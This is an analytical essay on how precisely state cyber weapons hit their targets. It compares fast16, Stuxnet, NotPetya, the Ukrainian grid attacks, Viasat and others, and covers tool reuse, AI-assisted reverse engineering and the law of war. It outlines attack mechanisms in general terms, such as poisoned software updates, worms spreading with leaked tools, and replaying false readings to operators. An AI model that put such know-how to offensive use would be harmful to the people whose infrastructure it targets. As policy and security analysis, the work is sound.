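SentinelOne's first account, *fast16* (2026), established that the fast16 program altered the results of high-precision engineering software. It named three likely targets, used for such purposes as crash tests, structural analysis and modelling the flow of water. The researchers had not identified everything fast16 was built to attack, and they feared that small, systematic errors could slow research, degrade engineered systems or even contribute to a catastrophe. *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, went further and described bridges and dams that might fail years after engineers designed them using false figures.

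In May, Symantec's *Fast16* gave a much narrower account. It confirmed one of the three candidates and added another program. Engineers use both programs to simulate many things, including car crashes, but fast16 interfered only with full simulations of explosions, under conditions that pointed to a nuclear device. Symantec did not completely rule out SentinelOne's wider fear, because some of the code might apply to other simulation software, but all the evidence it found pointed to nuclear detonations.

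Zero Day also revised the attack's likely effect. David Albright, the physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zero Day that false figures would probably never have reached a real device. He expected engineers to see their designs fail on screen, look for a fault that did not exist, and lose time and morale. Symantec was less sure how the engineers reacted, since an expert might have noticed that the results were inconsistent. The attackers seem to have added code for an older version of the simulation software after code for a newer one, possibly because they had learned that the engineers had gone back to the old version to avoid the failures.

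Fast16 could copy itself to other computers on the same network, but its makers designed it not to spread beyond that network. It copied itself for a different reason than Stuxnet did. SentinelOne pointed out that an engineer could expose the sabotage by repeating a calculation on a second computer, unless that computer was infected too.

The fast16 program recognised particular kinds of simulation, but it had nothing like the valve labels that tied the 2007 version of Stuxnet to Natanz, so it would presumably have interfered with the same simulations in any country's laboratory. Albright thought the evidence pointed to Iran as the target but could not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. Fast16 was therefore kept to one country by where the attackers released it and by the limit on its spread.

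There are no reports that fast16 harmed bystanders, but this is weaker evidence than it is for Stuxnet. Thousands of people looked for Stuxnet after its discovery, whereas nobody is publicly known to have noticed fast16 while it was active, even at its target.

### Did fast16 come before Stuxnet?

SentinelOne wrote that fast16 predated Stuxnet by at least five years. Antiy objected that this gap is measured to 2010, when Stuxnet became public, rather than to the first known Stuxnet attack, which Antiy dated to 2008. Antiy was certain that fast16 came first, but by much less than five years. Symantec put the gap at about two years, measured from fast16's oldest components to Stuxnet's first activity.

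Zero Day treated fast16 and Stuxnet as parts of one campaign and rejected the idea that fast16 came first in any important sense. The developers compiled fast16 on 30 August 2005, only two months before the internet addresses for Stuxnet were registered.

The disagreement is mostly about which dates to compare. The surviving fast16 code is about two years older than the earliest known copy of Stuxnet, but work on the two overlapped. Nobody knows when the attackers first released fast16, so the evidence doesn't justify Antiy's certainty about which was deployed first.

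Who made fast16 affects how much it adds to the case for precise cyber operations. Zero Day reported evidence that the United States, Israel or another ally probably did. If so, the two most selective sabotage programs known from that decade came from much the same governments in the same years, and were probably aimed at the same country's nuclear programme. They would then be poor evidence of what states in general can do, because they would show only what one well-informed campaign could do.

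### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017 the NotPetya malware began encrypting computers in Ukraine, and by the end of the day it had disabled companies on several continents. The British and American governments blamed Russia in February 2018. The White House called it "a reckless and indiscriminate cyber-attack" (quoted in Axios, *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation*, 2018). Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that Russian computers had been infected too (Fortune, 2018).

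American prosecutors later charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over NotPetya and other attacks, but no court has tested the charges. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) identifies the officers as members of Unit 74455, which security researchers call Sandworm.

*NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study by Steinberg, Stepan and Neary (2021), describes how the attackers broke into a Ukrainian company whose program, M.E.Doc, about 80 per cent of the country's businesses used to pay their taxes. They hid a backdoor in the program's updates. Foreign companies with Ukrainian offices also used M.E.Doc, and the shipping company Maersk had a copy on a computer in Odessa.

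Once inside a company, NotPetya copied itself from machine to machine, partly with a tool stolen from the NSA. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) found that NotPetya spread through Maersk's network in seven minutes and had encrypted the infected machines within about an hour. It displayed a ransom demand, but its makers had provided no way to recover the data.

NotPetya had no check comparable to Stuxnet's search for particular controllers and motors. It was built to harm Windows computers in general, so it did damage wherever it spread. The distinction between spread and harm, which is important in judging Stuxnet, therefore barely applies to NotPetya.

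Both fast16 and NotPetya spread through their victims' internal networks, so their reach depended on how each victim had connected its computers. A program that spreads this way can be confined to one building or travel round the world. fast16 was probably tightly confined, because a weapons laboratory has good reason to keep its network small and separate. Maersk, a victim of NotPetya, had staff in 130 countries, and Steinberg and colleagues blame its losses largely on its failure to divide its network into sections.

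Maersk carried almost a fifth of the world's sea freight. NotPetya paralysed 17 of its 76 port terminals, where cranes stopped and lorries queued at closed gates. Staff took orders through WhatsApp and private email accounts. They could not rebuild the network without a copy of the data that controlled access to it. The only copy NotPetya had not wiped was in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the office before the attack. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so employees carried it to Britain by way of Nigeria.

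Hospitals also suffered. Heritage Valley, a health system in Pennsylvania, lost its patient histories and laboratory records. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, it could not use its most important computer systems, including those for surgery and cardiology, for about a week.

### What NotPetya cost

The usual estimate of the damage is $10 billion, from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to President Trump, confirmed to Wired in 2018. Public accounts give this total but not the method officials used to reach it.

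In an article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral student, tried to trace the losses but could attribute only about $4.9 billion to particular companies or to Ukraine. He assumed the remaining victims had lost little, since large public companies would have had to report a serious loss.

That method leaves out people who lost money even though their own computers weren't infected. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared the profits of companies that bought from NotPetya's direct victims with those of other companies. It estimated that the victims' customers lost $7.3 billion, about four times what the direct victims reported. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. The study found no significant effect on the customers' own customers.

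| Estimate | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| White House | All damage, by an unpublished method | $10 billion |
| Johansmeyer | Losses traced to named companies and to Ukraine | $4.9 billion |
| Crosignani and colleagues | Losses reported by eight companies hit directly | About $1.8 billion |
| Crosignani and colleagues | Lost profits of those companies' customers | $7.3 billion |

The two figures from Crosignani and colleagues add up to about $9.1 billion, close to the White House total. This may be a coincidence, because their study excluded firms in Ukraine and Russia, government agencies and hospitals, and outsiders cannot tell whether the White House assessment included customers.

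Even a single company's losses are uncertain. For the drug maker Merck, Crosignani and colleagues give $670 million, Steinberg and colleagues give $870 million, and Johansmeyer uses insurance data that add up to almost $1.7 billion. The public evidence supports total losses of several billion dollars, but not a more exact figure.

Ukraine had about 75 per cent of reported NotPetya infections, according to Idaho National Laboratory, so the attack looks fairly well aimed at Ukraine when measured by the number of infected organisations. But Ukraine's losses of up to $560 million were only about 11 per cent of the losses Johansmeyer traced, which makes NotPetya look financially like an attack on multinational companies.

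Russia's own losses are harder to establish. NotPetya infected the state-controlled oil company Rosneft and, according to Steinberg and colleagues, the gas company Gazprom. Johansmeyer estimated the total harm to Russia at $245 million. He began with the share of revenue that Maersk and Merck had lost, applied it to Rosneft and the bank Sberbank, and took a fifth of the result because the two Russian companies had kept operating. He then scaled this up to cover other Russian victims. He conceded that the fraction was arbitrary, but even three times his estimate would be less than 0.05 per cent of Russia's economic output.

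Johansmeyer concluded that the world had absorbed NotPetya easily and that governments worry too much about cyberattacks spilling over. He is probably right that the attack did not threaten any large economy. But a loss that is small relative to a country's output can still be serious for those who bear it, and his figures do not measure the harm of a week without cardiology systems at a hospital that had no part in the conflict.

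### The power cuts in Ukraine

The same GRU unit is accused of two earlier attacks that were much more confined to their targets. On 23 December 2015 hackers took over control computers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and switched off substations, leaving about 225,000 customers without power. A year later a program called Industroyer cut power to part of Kyiv by sending commands to equipment at one transmission station.

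Maschmeyer found that the first attack lost its effect within six hours and the second within 75 minutes. The second took 31 months to prepare, a year longer than the first, and he judged that it achieved only part of what the hackers wanted.

In 2015 the hackers chose what to switch off and did it by hand, so the attack could not spread to another company by itself. Industroyer, used in 2016, acted automatically, but on equipment at a station the hackers had already selected. In both cases Ukrainian engineers did much to limit the harm by switching the power back on manually. The attackers' mistakes may also have helped. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the 2016 attackers had meant to disable protective devices so that restoring the power would damage equipment, but had made errors in the code.

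Both operations were precise in that they hit the systems the attackers had chosen. This precision did not protect the public, because those systems supplied homes and businesses in the middle of winter.

A more recent attack on a power system, in Poland on 29 December 2025, is well documented in public sources. CERT Polska, the national computer incident response team, reported that attackers had struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating electricity, and the heating stayed on. Investigators suspected Russian hackers but disagreed about which group. The attackers had clearly selected their sites, but the lack of harm to the public is weak evidence of restraint, because security software blocked the destructive program at the heating plant.

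### The Viasat attack

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. The Ukrainian military was among its users. Viasat said the hackers had entered the system that manages the network and used it to send commands that overwrote part of the modems' memory. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia that May.

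The attack cut off several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands in other European countries. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost its remote connection to 5,800 wind turbines. The turbines kept producing electricity automatically, but technicians could no longer monitor or reset them remotely. Viasat eventually shipped almost 30,000 replacement modems.

By a simple count of victims, this attack was less precise than NotPetya, since most of the customers it cut off were outside Ukraine. But it did far less harm to each victim. A new modem put most customers back online, while NotPetya forced Maersk to rebuild its whole computer network.

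The hackers did not use a self-copying program, so the attack could not spread beyond the equipment they sent commands to. Viasat said the attack affected only one part of KA-SAT, used mainly by ordinary consumers, and did not reach the government customers that Viasat served directly. The companies running the network had divided it this way, so the attack's limited reach is not evidence that the hackers were being careful.

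### The Iranian steelworks

On 27 June 2022 a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow announced that it had attacked three Iranian steel companies. One of them, Mobarakeh Steel, had very probably helped to spread Stuxnet twelve years earlier. The group published what looked like security camera footage from another, Khuzestan Steel, in which workers walk away from a machine before it spills molten metal and starts a fire. The group said it had carried out the attack carefully to protect innocent people. Israeli media linked the attack to Israel, but no government has accepted responsibility.

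Khuzestan Steel's chief executive said the company had prevented any damage to its production lines, and local media reported that the plant was idle at the time because of a power cut. Outsiders have not been able to determine how much the fire destroyed.

If the footage is genuine, the attackers could probably see the hall and waited until it looked empty, whereas Stuxnet had no known check for people. But a camera shows only part of a building, and no one can be sure what molten steel will set on fire, so luck may partly explain why no injuries were reported.

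Predatory Sparrow wanted credit for the sabotage, so it did not have to keep its work hidden for years as Stuxnet's makers did. It is unknown how long the group took to get into the plant's controls and learn how the machine worked.

### Skill, intelligence or concern

| Operation | Apparent target | What confined the spread | What confined the harm | Who else was hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast16, from 2005 | Nuclear weapon simulations, probably in Iran | A limit to the local network | Checks for one kind of simulation | Nobody known |
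| Stuxnet, 2007–2010 | Centrifuges at Natanz | Project files at first, later only weak limits | Checks on controllers and equipment | Owners of about 100,000 infected computers |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | Three electricity companies | Control by hand | Manual repair | About 225,000 customers |
| Ukrainian grid, 2016 | One transmission station | A preselected site | Manual repair, perhaps coding errors | Residents of part of Kyiv |
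| NotPetya, 2017 | Organisations in Ukraine | The edges of company networks | Nothing comparable to Stuxnet's checks | Organisations in at least 65 countries |
| Viasat, 2022 | Probably Ukrainian military communications | Divisions within the satellite network | Equipment that worked without a connection | Tens of thousands of customers across Europe |
| Iranian steelworks, 2022 | Three steel companies | Apparently, control by the attackers | Timing, by the attackers' account | Nobody known |
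| Polish energy sites, 2025 | Wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a heating plant | Preselected sites | Security software, and farms that ran on their own | No loss of power or heat |

An attack can miss its target because its makers lack the skill to confine it, know too little about the systems it will reach, or do not care. NotPetya is the best case for testing these explanations because there is so much evidence about it.

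Lack of skill is the least convincing explanation for NotPetya's imprecision. If the US indictment is right, the same unit had attacked a single transmission station six months earlier, so it could direct a program at chosen equipment. The unit may have been in a hurry. Maschmeyer puts NotPetya's development time at six months, about a fifth of the time spent on the 2016 power cut, which would have left little time to study how the program would spread. Yet nobody has identified a deadline that forced the attackers to release it when they did.

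The security company ESET reported in July 2017 that the hidden code in M.E.Doc collected the official registration number of each organisation that used it, which would have let the attackers identify exactly whose computers they could enter. They probably did not know how each Ukrainian office connected to its parent company. Stuxnet's makers seem to have had the same gap in their knowledge when the worm escaped through an Iranian contractor's customers. But the M.E.Doc attackers needed no special intelligence to see that foreign companies used Ukrainian tax software, or that a self-copying program might spread through those companies' networks abroad.

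Russia may have wanted some of the foreign losses from NotPetya. Steinberg and colleagues argue that it meant to punish companies for doing business in Ukraine, which would make Maersk an intended victim and NotPetya less imprecise than it looks. Crosignani and colleagues write instead that the attack spread beyond its target inadvertently, and a Lawfare review of Maschmeyer's later book also treats the worldwide damage as a mistake. The infections at the Russian companies Rosneft and Gazprom are good evidence that the attackers did not intend everything that happened. Most likely, they accepted harm to foreign companies in Ukraine and made little effort to find out how much further the attack would spread.

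BadRabbit, another program attributed to the same group, is only weak evidence for this. It appeared later in 2017 after about a year of development, and Maschmeyer lists its spread as controlled, which would mean that the group could confine an attack when it took the time. However, Johansmeyer notes that BadRabbit hit Russia hard, which is a strange result for a well-controlled Russian operation.

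The public record does not show whether the hackers who attacked Viasat could have separated Ukrainian modems from the rest. They needed the network to fail just as the invasion began, and may have preferred a wide failure to the risk of missing the modems they needed to disable.

It is also hard to show that the attackers in the more precise cases cared about bystanders. Stuxnet's makers had a selfish reason to spare other factories, because damaging them would have drawn attention, and the makers of fast16 probably had the same reason. The hackers behind NotPetya and the Viasat attack needed to stay hidden only until the damage began, so harm to bystanders after that could not spoil the operation.

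## What others can reuse once a cyber weapon is discovered

NotPetya spread partly with a tool that the NSA had built for its own operations and then lost. The agency did not intend to harm Maersk or a hospital in Pennsylvania, and if it had used the tool against a single chosen computer, the operation would have counted as precise. A weapon can hit only its target when its makers use it and still cause harm later when others reuse it.

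A program usually stays on the computers it has infected, unlike a bomb, which destroys itself along with its target. Anyone who finds the program can copy it exactly and study it for as long as they like. Attackers sometimes hide a program in an opponent's network long before a conflict so they can activate it later. If the opponent finds it, the attackers may never find out.

### Ideas, techniques and code

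Others can reuse the idea behind a weapon, its techniques or its code. The idea is the knowledge that a kind of attack works. People used to say that the only real secret of the atomic bomb was that someone could build one. Similarly, the computer scientist Tony Hoare warned of a common programming error in 1981, but most people took the danger seriously only in 1988, when the Morris worm exploited it across the early internet. Stuxnet showed that malware could attack machinery behind an air gap, which had previously been a theory.

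Someone who has read a good description of a technique, such as showing operators old readings while the machinery malfunctions, can write new code for it. Copying the existing code saves that work, but changing it reliably requires reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program operates. A handful of researchers at private companies reverse-engineered Stuxnet, partly in their spare time, and intelligence agencies have experts at least as good. CIA documents leaked in 2017 describe a programme for reusing malicious software from other sources, including other countries' operations.

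A software company can disable copied code by fixing the flaw it depends on. Nobody can withdraw an idea.

### What Stuxnet offered to imitators

Stuxnet's payload fitted only one plant's equipment, so it was of little direct use to anyone else. An imitator would have needed equally detailed knowledge of another plant and a way to test the result. The payload's precision therefore gave other plants some protection from copies as well as from the original worm.

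The parts that got the worm into ordinary computers were far more general because they relied on flaws in Windows. Criminals began using one of these flaws within weeks of the first news reports in July 2010. Microsoft released a fix in August, but it protected only people who installed it. Nobody has counted the criminal incidents that followed.

Stuxnet's makers probably reused more of it than anyone else. Duqu, a spying program found in 2011, shared so much code with Stuxnet that Symantec thought Duqu's creators must have had access to Stuxnet's source code, the form in which programmers write a program. This suggests that some of the money spent on Stuxnet was an investment in later operations.

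### Langner's blueprint

Langner warned that future attackers could use Stuxnet as a blueprint. In his 2011 talk he said the method was generic and would work just as well in a power station or a car factory. He also said that most of the possible targets were in the United States, Europe and Japan. Two years later he added that Stuxnet had shown attackers how to reach a well-guarded plant through its contractors.

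Interest in industrial systems grew after Stuxnet was discovered. In March 2011 a Moscow company offered a package of 22 attack programs for industrial control software, half of which exploited flaws that had no fix. In January 2012 researchers published flaws in controllers from five manufacturers. However, reports of such flaws had been appearing since 2007, so some of this would have happened without Stuxnet. In late 2010 someone on a jihadist forum cited the worm in a call for attacks on power plants, but gave no details.

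The closest known imitation of Stuxnet is a program called Irongate, which researchers described in 2016. Like Stuxnet, it recorded normal readings and replayed them to operators, but it worked only against a simulated Siemens controller. It has no known victims. Its author was clearly not one of Stuxnet's makers and may have written it as an exercise.

Iran had more reason than anyone to copy Stuxnet. It reportedly set aside $1 billion for cyber attack and defence, and it was apparently behind the Shamoon attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco in August 2012. Shamoon erased the disks of office computers at a set time. It did not affect the separate network that ran the oil production machinery, and it contained nothing like Stuxnet's payload. If this was retaliation, Iran had copied the idea of attacking another state's industry with software but used a much simpler method.

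In a more worrying case in 2017, hackers put malicious software on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The intrusion was discovered after it caused the plant to shut down. Langner had specifically warned about such systems. The hackers wrote their program for a different make of controller from the one Stuxnet targeted. There is no public evidence that they used Stuxnet's code, and they could have had the idea without Stuxnet.

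Sixteen years after Stuxnet's discovery, Langner looks right about the example it set, but the wave of copies has not come. Lindsay's view that attacks on machinery are harder than people assume explains this fairly well, since a blueprint for Natanz leaves out most of what an attacker needs to know about a refinery. Some imitations may also have gone unnoticed, since fast16 went undetected for two decades.

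### The leak of 2017

The most harmful known reuse of a state's cyber tools followed the Shadow Brokers' publication of NSA files in April 2017. The files included EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers through a flaw in their file sharing. On 12 May a worm called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread around the world, encrypting computers and demanding a ransom. Within days Europol, the European Union's police agency, reported more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries. Hospitals in England cancelled thousands of appointments. Britain and the United States later blamed North Korea for WannaCry. NotPetya, which also used EternalBlue, followed in June.

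EternalBlue was only a means of entry, with no payload tied to a particular plant, so the makers of WannaCry and NotPetya could combine it with their own payloads within weeks of its leak. The NSA's choice of targets, however careful, was not built into the tool. Stuxnet's code included checks for its intended target, and anyone who reused its payload would have had to remove or work around them.

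Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group which other researchers link to China had used versions of NSA tools since March 2016, a year before EternalBlue was leaked. Symantec thought the group had probably rebuilt the tools from traces of an NSA attack. If so, the NSA had exposed its tools simply by using them. This case weakens the objection that WannaCry, which used EternalBlue, was a failure of NSA security and no argument against using such tools.

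### Telling the software's maker

An attacker can reduce this danger by reporting the flaw to the software's maker once the operation is over. The maker then releases a fix, and copied code that depends on the flaw stops working on every computer where the fix is installed.

An attacker who discloses a flaw so that it can be fixed also loses the use of it in future operations. Disclosure would have been especially harmful to the Stuxnet operation, because its makers wanted to keep damaging centrifuges for years, and a fix might have shut them out or led investigators to the worm. An attacker could instead warn only friendly governments and companies, which keeps the flaw usable but leaves everyone else unprotected. In the US, officials decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for the government's own use.

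The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and had warned Microsoft only after learning of the theft. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March that year, a month before the leak, almost two months before WannaCry and more than three months before NotPetya. Many organisations had not installed it when the attacks began. Some ran old versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer routinely fixed. NotPetya could also spread using passwords it collected from infected machines, so it could move from a computer without the fix to others that had it.

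Hackers also study fixes to find the flaws they repair, then attack people who have not yet updated, sometimes within days. Disclosure therefore works best when owners update quickly, which operators of industrial plants often can't do. It also doesn't stop imitators from using the weapon's ideas and techniques with a different flaw.

### What AI has changed

Reverse engineering used to take so much skilled work that few people could do it, which gave old weapons some protection. SentinelOne found that a copy of fast16 had been in a public collection for nearly a decade and that almost no antivirus program recognised it as malicious.

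AI helped researchers understand fast16, but at first only as an assistant. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), which reproduces an account by SentinelOne's researchers, five leading AI models failed to analyse it on their own. At best they mistook it for a program that hides other malicious software, as most human experts had at first. When a person directed the work, two of the models cut three weeks of expert work to eight to ten hours, and a less experienced analyst could do it. If three weeks means about 120 hours, the work went 12 to 15 times faster, although some of the saving may have come from researchers already knowing what to look for.

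In July 2026 SentinelOne published a harder test. Each model had to work through the investigation in eight stages without internet access, starting with the program. Later stages added engineering software that might have been the target, followed by published reports on fast16, which the model had to check against its own evidence.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Never passed the first stage, despite running for up to two days at a time |
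| GLM-5.2 | One run on a $100 budget, with a decent attempt at the first stage |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Got further but did not finish |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Finished all three runs |

GPT-5.6 Sol also made serious mistakes. In one run, it found that fast16's search patterns matched parts of two unrelated engineering programs and proposed that fast16 was a harmless compatibility tool. It dropped the theory after finding that fast16 would have made only scattered, meaningless changes to those programs. SentinelOne concluded that the patterns were loose enough to put other software at risk, so fast16 may have been somewhat less precise than its narrow purpose suggests.

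There were few runs, and people set the goals, chose when to release evidence and caught important errors. Red Sky Alliance's text describes one model family finishing the test, whereas SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026), an announcement for a September webinar, reports that two out of six did. By either account, the best models could now complete, under supervision, a task that every model working alone had failed a few months earlier.

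Fast16 was also a case that experts had already solved. Zhang (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, tested five models on 19 private programs that experts had written from scratch, so that no model could have seen their source code. The researchers made 262 versions of these programs with protections that hinder analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol again did best, but its average score was 61.4 per cent and it fully solved only 31.5 per cent of the versions. These scores only reflect models available in the summer of 2026.

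Other work has gone beyond understanding programs to rebuilding their source code, which a programmer can change far more easily than the finished version. *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (Zorz, November 2026) reports that the security company Intezer used AI to reconstruct source code for the messaging program Slack, Apple's Finder and a backdoor used by Turla, a spying group that Western governments link to Russia.

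An unidentified researcher had published a reconstruction of Stuxnet's source code two months earlier, as Tom's Hardware reported on 9 September in *Researcher reverse-engineers infamous Stuxnet malware source code*. In *How the mighty have fallen*, Amir (2026) asked whether AI had helped, without claiming that it had.

The reconstruction probably adds little to the immediate danger. Copies of the worm and detailed analyses of it had been public for years, Microsoft fixed the flaws long ago, and the payload is built for the equipment at one plant as it was before 2010. Age also limits the direct reuse of fast16, because its central component cannot run on Windows 7 or later.

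The flaws that a newly discovered weapon exploits may still be unpatched, and the time potential victims have to protect themselves depends partly on how long others need to understand the weapon. If AI cuts that from weeks to hours, imitators can act sooner, but defenders can also find the flaws and warn the software's maker sooner. The faster analysis may still help imitators more, because defenders must install the fix on every vulnerable computer, while an imitator needs only some that lack it. This applies mainly to means of entry, since analyzing Stuxnet faster does not show anyone how another plant works.

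## Why states want precision, and what the law of war requires

Stuxnet's makers spent years learning about the valves, converters and rotors of a single plant. States put in this much effort for several reasons, most of them selfish. The law of war also requires attackers to take care, but it may not have covered the operation at Natanz, and even a precise attack can be illegal.

### What a state gains from precision

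Secrecy was the most pressing reason for Stuxnet's makers to want precision. The checks on the payload kept it from damaging machinery elsewhere, which would have drawn attention, but the worm's wide spread and the crashes it caused exposed the operation.

Britain's National Cyber Force, which runs the country's offensive cyber operations, also sees an advantage in hiding the cause of an attack. Its *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) says the force sometimes intends that opponents never realise a cyber operation is behind their problems. Opponents' loss of confidence in their technology can then outlast the direct effect. Something similar reportedly happened at Natanz before anyone had discovered the worm. According to David Sanger, the Iranians distrusted their instruments so much that they posted people in the plant to radio back what they saw.

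States also want precision to avoid a wider conflict. In 1940 German bombers aiming for the London docks hit central London by mistake. British bombers then attacked factories and an airport in Berlin, and hit homes as well. Soon afterwards Hitler began the Blitz, apparently in retaliation.

Stuxnet did not lead to open war, but its precision was not the only reason. For most of the campaign, Iran did not know that anyone was attacking it. Once Iran knew, it apparently retaliated against Saudi Aramco. Matthews (2026), in *The secret cyber attack war is coming into the open*, quotes Jason Healey's view that the attack on Iran's enrichment programme and Edward Snowden's leaks did not deter America's rivals but "emboldened those states to quickly match the U.S." His view is hard to test. Hackers in Russia had already attacked Estonia's government and banks in 2007, three years before anyone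 discovered Stuxnet, so at least some of these rivals did not need its example.

A third concern is damage to allies and to the attacker's own economy. The Hudson Institute's *Law and the Worm*, an essay written soon after Stuxnet's discovery, describes how American planners decided against a cyberattack on Iraq's French-made air defence network because they feared it would also disable cash machines in Paris. Such fears were reasonable. Acton, in *Cyber Weapons and Precision-Guided Munitions*, cites a reported American attack in 2008 on a terrorist website in Saudi Arabia. The attack disrupted more than 300 other servers because the attackers did not understand the system well enough.

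Stuxnet spread to Chevron and to tens of thousands of computers outside Iran, but it is not known to have damaged an ally's machinery.

Precision can also make an operation look more legitimate to voters and allies. When the National Cyber Force published its principles, the UK government contrasted its own operations with the "reckless and indiscriminate activities" of its opponents. Rowe notes that some people praised Stuxnet as "clean" cyberwarfare. But the United States and Israel could not openly claim credit for restraint, because they have never admitted to the operation.

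Finally, precise cyber operations give leaders more options. In 2014 Eric Rosenbach, then a US assistant secretary of defense, said they would be most useful in "the space between" diplomacy and sanctions on one side and military action on the other. Acton quotes the remark as evidence of how officials think. This reason fits Stuxnet well, because President Bush reportedly wanted an alternative to both bombing Natanz and relying on negotiations.

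### Does precision make force easier to choose?

A leader who has a precise cyber weapon may use it when they would otherwise have avoided violence. Acton compares cyber weapons with guided bombs and cruise missiles, which usually kill fewer civilians than unguided weapons and put fewer of the attacker's own people at risk. He argues that these advantages made leaders readier to use force and slowed the loss of public support during long campaigns. He expects cyber weapons to lower the threshold for using force further.

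A weapon that does less harm per attack can still do more harm overall if leaders use it more often. For example, if a hypothetical new weapon did a tenth as much harm per attack as an old one, but leaders used it 20 times as often, total harm would double.

Guided weapons also tempted governments to expect too much. The United States and its allies relied mainly on them in Yugoslavia in 1999, in Libya in 2011 and against Islamic State from 2014. Acton counts only Yugoslavia as an indisputable success for attacks from a distance, and even that campaign took 78 days of bombing, during which the coalition nearly collapsed. He thinks states will want to use cyber weapons well before they know how to use them effectively.

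Guided weapons changed what the public will accept. The Hudson Institute essay notes that commanders in the Second World War dropped thousands of unguided bombs on cities, and argues that a modern democracy would probably not be allowed to do the same. In the 1990s American pilots sometimes attacked Iraqi air defence sites with guided bombs filled with cement instead of explosive. Acton suggests that people may hold cyber operations to an even higher standard, at least when the attacking state could have built a more discriminating weapon.

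This reply depends on the public knowing who carried out the attack. Acton himself notes that a state can deny a cyberattack more plausibly than an air strike, so harming bystanders poses less risk to its reputation. Higher standards therefore do less to restrain covert sabotage than open bombing.

Supporters of cyber operations can also argue that such operations replace something worse. Whether Stuxnet did so depends on what would have happened without it. The worm probably saved lives if the alternative was an air strike, but if the alternative was more talks, it added sabotage to a dispute that might have stayed peaceful. Officials' accounts show that people around Bush were urging a strike, but not that he would have ordered one.

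RUSI's 2026 commentary *Licence to Operate* notes that the United States used cyber operations alongside conventional force in its recent military actions in Venezuela and Iran. These cases don't suggest that cyber operations generally replace bombs. The commentary also reports that Germany is drafting a law that could allow greater use of offensive cyber powers in peacetime.

Governments often use cyber operations. Martin (2026), in *King Charles opens new HQ for National Cyber Force*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Force says it operates every day and that the government has committed £5 billion to it through 2030. But much of the work it describes, such as removing images of child abuse from the internet and disrupting terrorist propaganda, damages nothing, so a growing number of cyber operations is weak evidence that states are using more force.

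### The rules for attacks in war

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the sides in an armed conflict may fight. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out its main rules on attacks. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but its rules of distinction and proportionality still bind them as customary law, which consists of rules that states treat as binding even without a treaty.

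- **Distinction** allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and damaging it would bring a definite military advantage.
- **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage expected.
- **Precautions** require attackers to do what they feasibly can to check the target and reduce civilian harm. They must call off an attack if they learn that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive.
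- **The ban on indiscriminate attacks** covers attacks that nobody has directed at a particular military objective. It also covers weapons that nobody can aim, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires.

Proportionality depends on what attackers could reasonably expect when they decided to attack. A reckless attack can therefore break the rule even if it hurts nobody, while serious harm that a careful attacker didn't foresee may not violate it. Stuxnet isn't known to have damaged machinery elsewhere, but that doesn't settle whether its makers acted lawfully.

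An attack can also hit exactly its intended target and still violate the principle of distinction. In October 2026 hackers manipulated the defrosting controls of refrigerators and freezers at more than 700 shops in France, destroying food and causing fires in at least 15 places. According to Matthews, France blamed a unit affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and Iran denied responsibility. In a war, such an attack would almost certainly be unlawful, even if it hit only the intended freezers, because food shops are normally civilian objects.

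Checking the target is a separate problem from aiming the weapon. During the bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, American planners knew the street address of a military supply office but matched it to the wrong building. The weapons hit the point the planners had chosen, which was the Chinese embassy. Acton calls such a strike precise but not accurate. Stuxnet could have gone wrong in the same way, because it could check a plant only against the description its makers had written into the code.

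### Two conditions for a cyber weapon

The law of war bans a weapon outright as indiscriminate only if nobody could use it in a way that complies with distinction and proportionality. Few weapons are banned on this ground, because an attacker can lawfully use almost any weapon where only enemy forces are present.

To meet the test, a cyber weapon must satisfy two technical conditions. The attacker must be able to direct it at a chosen target, and it must then do as little significant harm as possible to anything else.

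The Morris worm of 1988 would fail both conditions, because it had no chosen target and its spread overloaded the computers it reached. An attack that floods a website with traffic easily meets the first but may fail the second if other websites share the same connection or server.

Stuxnet meets both conditions fairly well, apart from the crashes it caused. But this shows only that someone could use such a weapon lawfully. Each attack with it must still follow all the rules.

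### One computer, two users

An attack can meet the first condition without meeting the second when a military and a civilian user depend on the same machine. Suppose an army's air defence command and a hospital both rely on one server. A program that disables only that server meets the first condition.

The server's military use probably makes it a military objective, so attacking it may satisfy the principle of distinction. The attacker must then weigh the expected harm to the hospital against the advantage of disabling the air defences. If the hospital uses the server only for staff timetables and can manage on paper for a day, the attack may be lawful. If the intensive care unit needs it to calculate drug doses, the same attack could kill patients and would be much harder to justify. The code is identical in both cases, so no one can tell from the code alone whether the attack is lawful.

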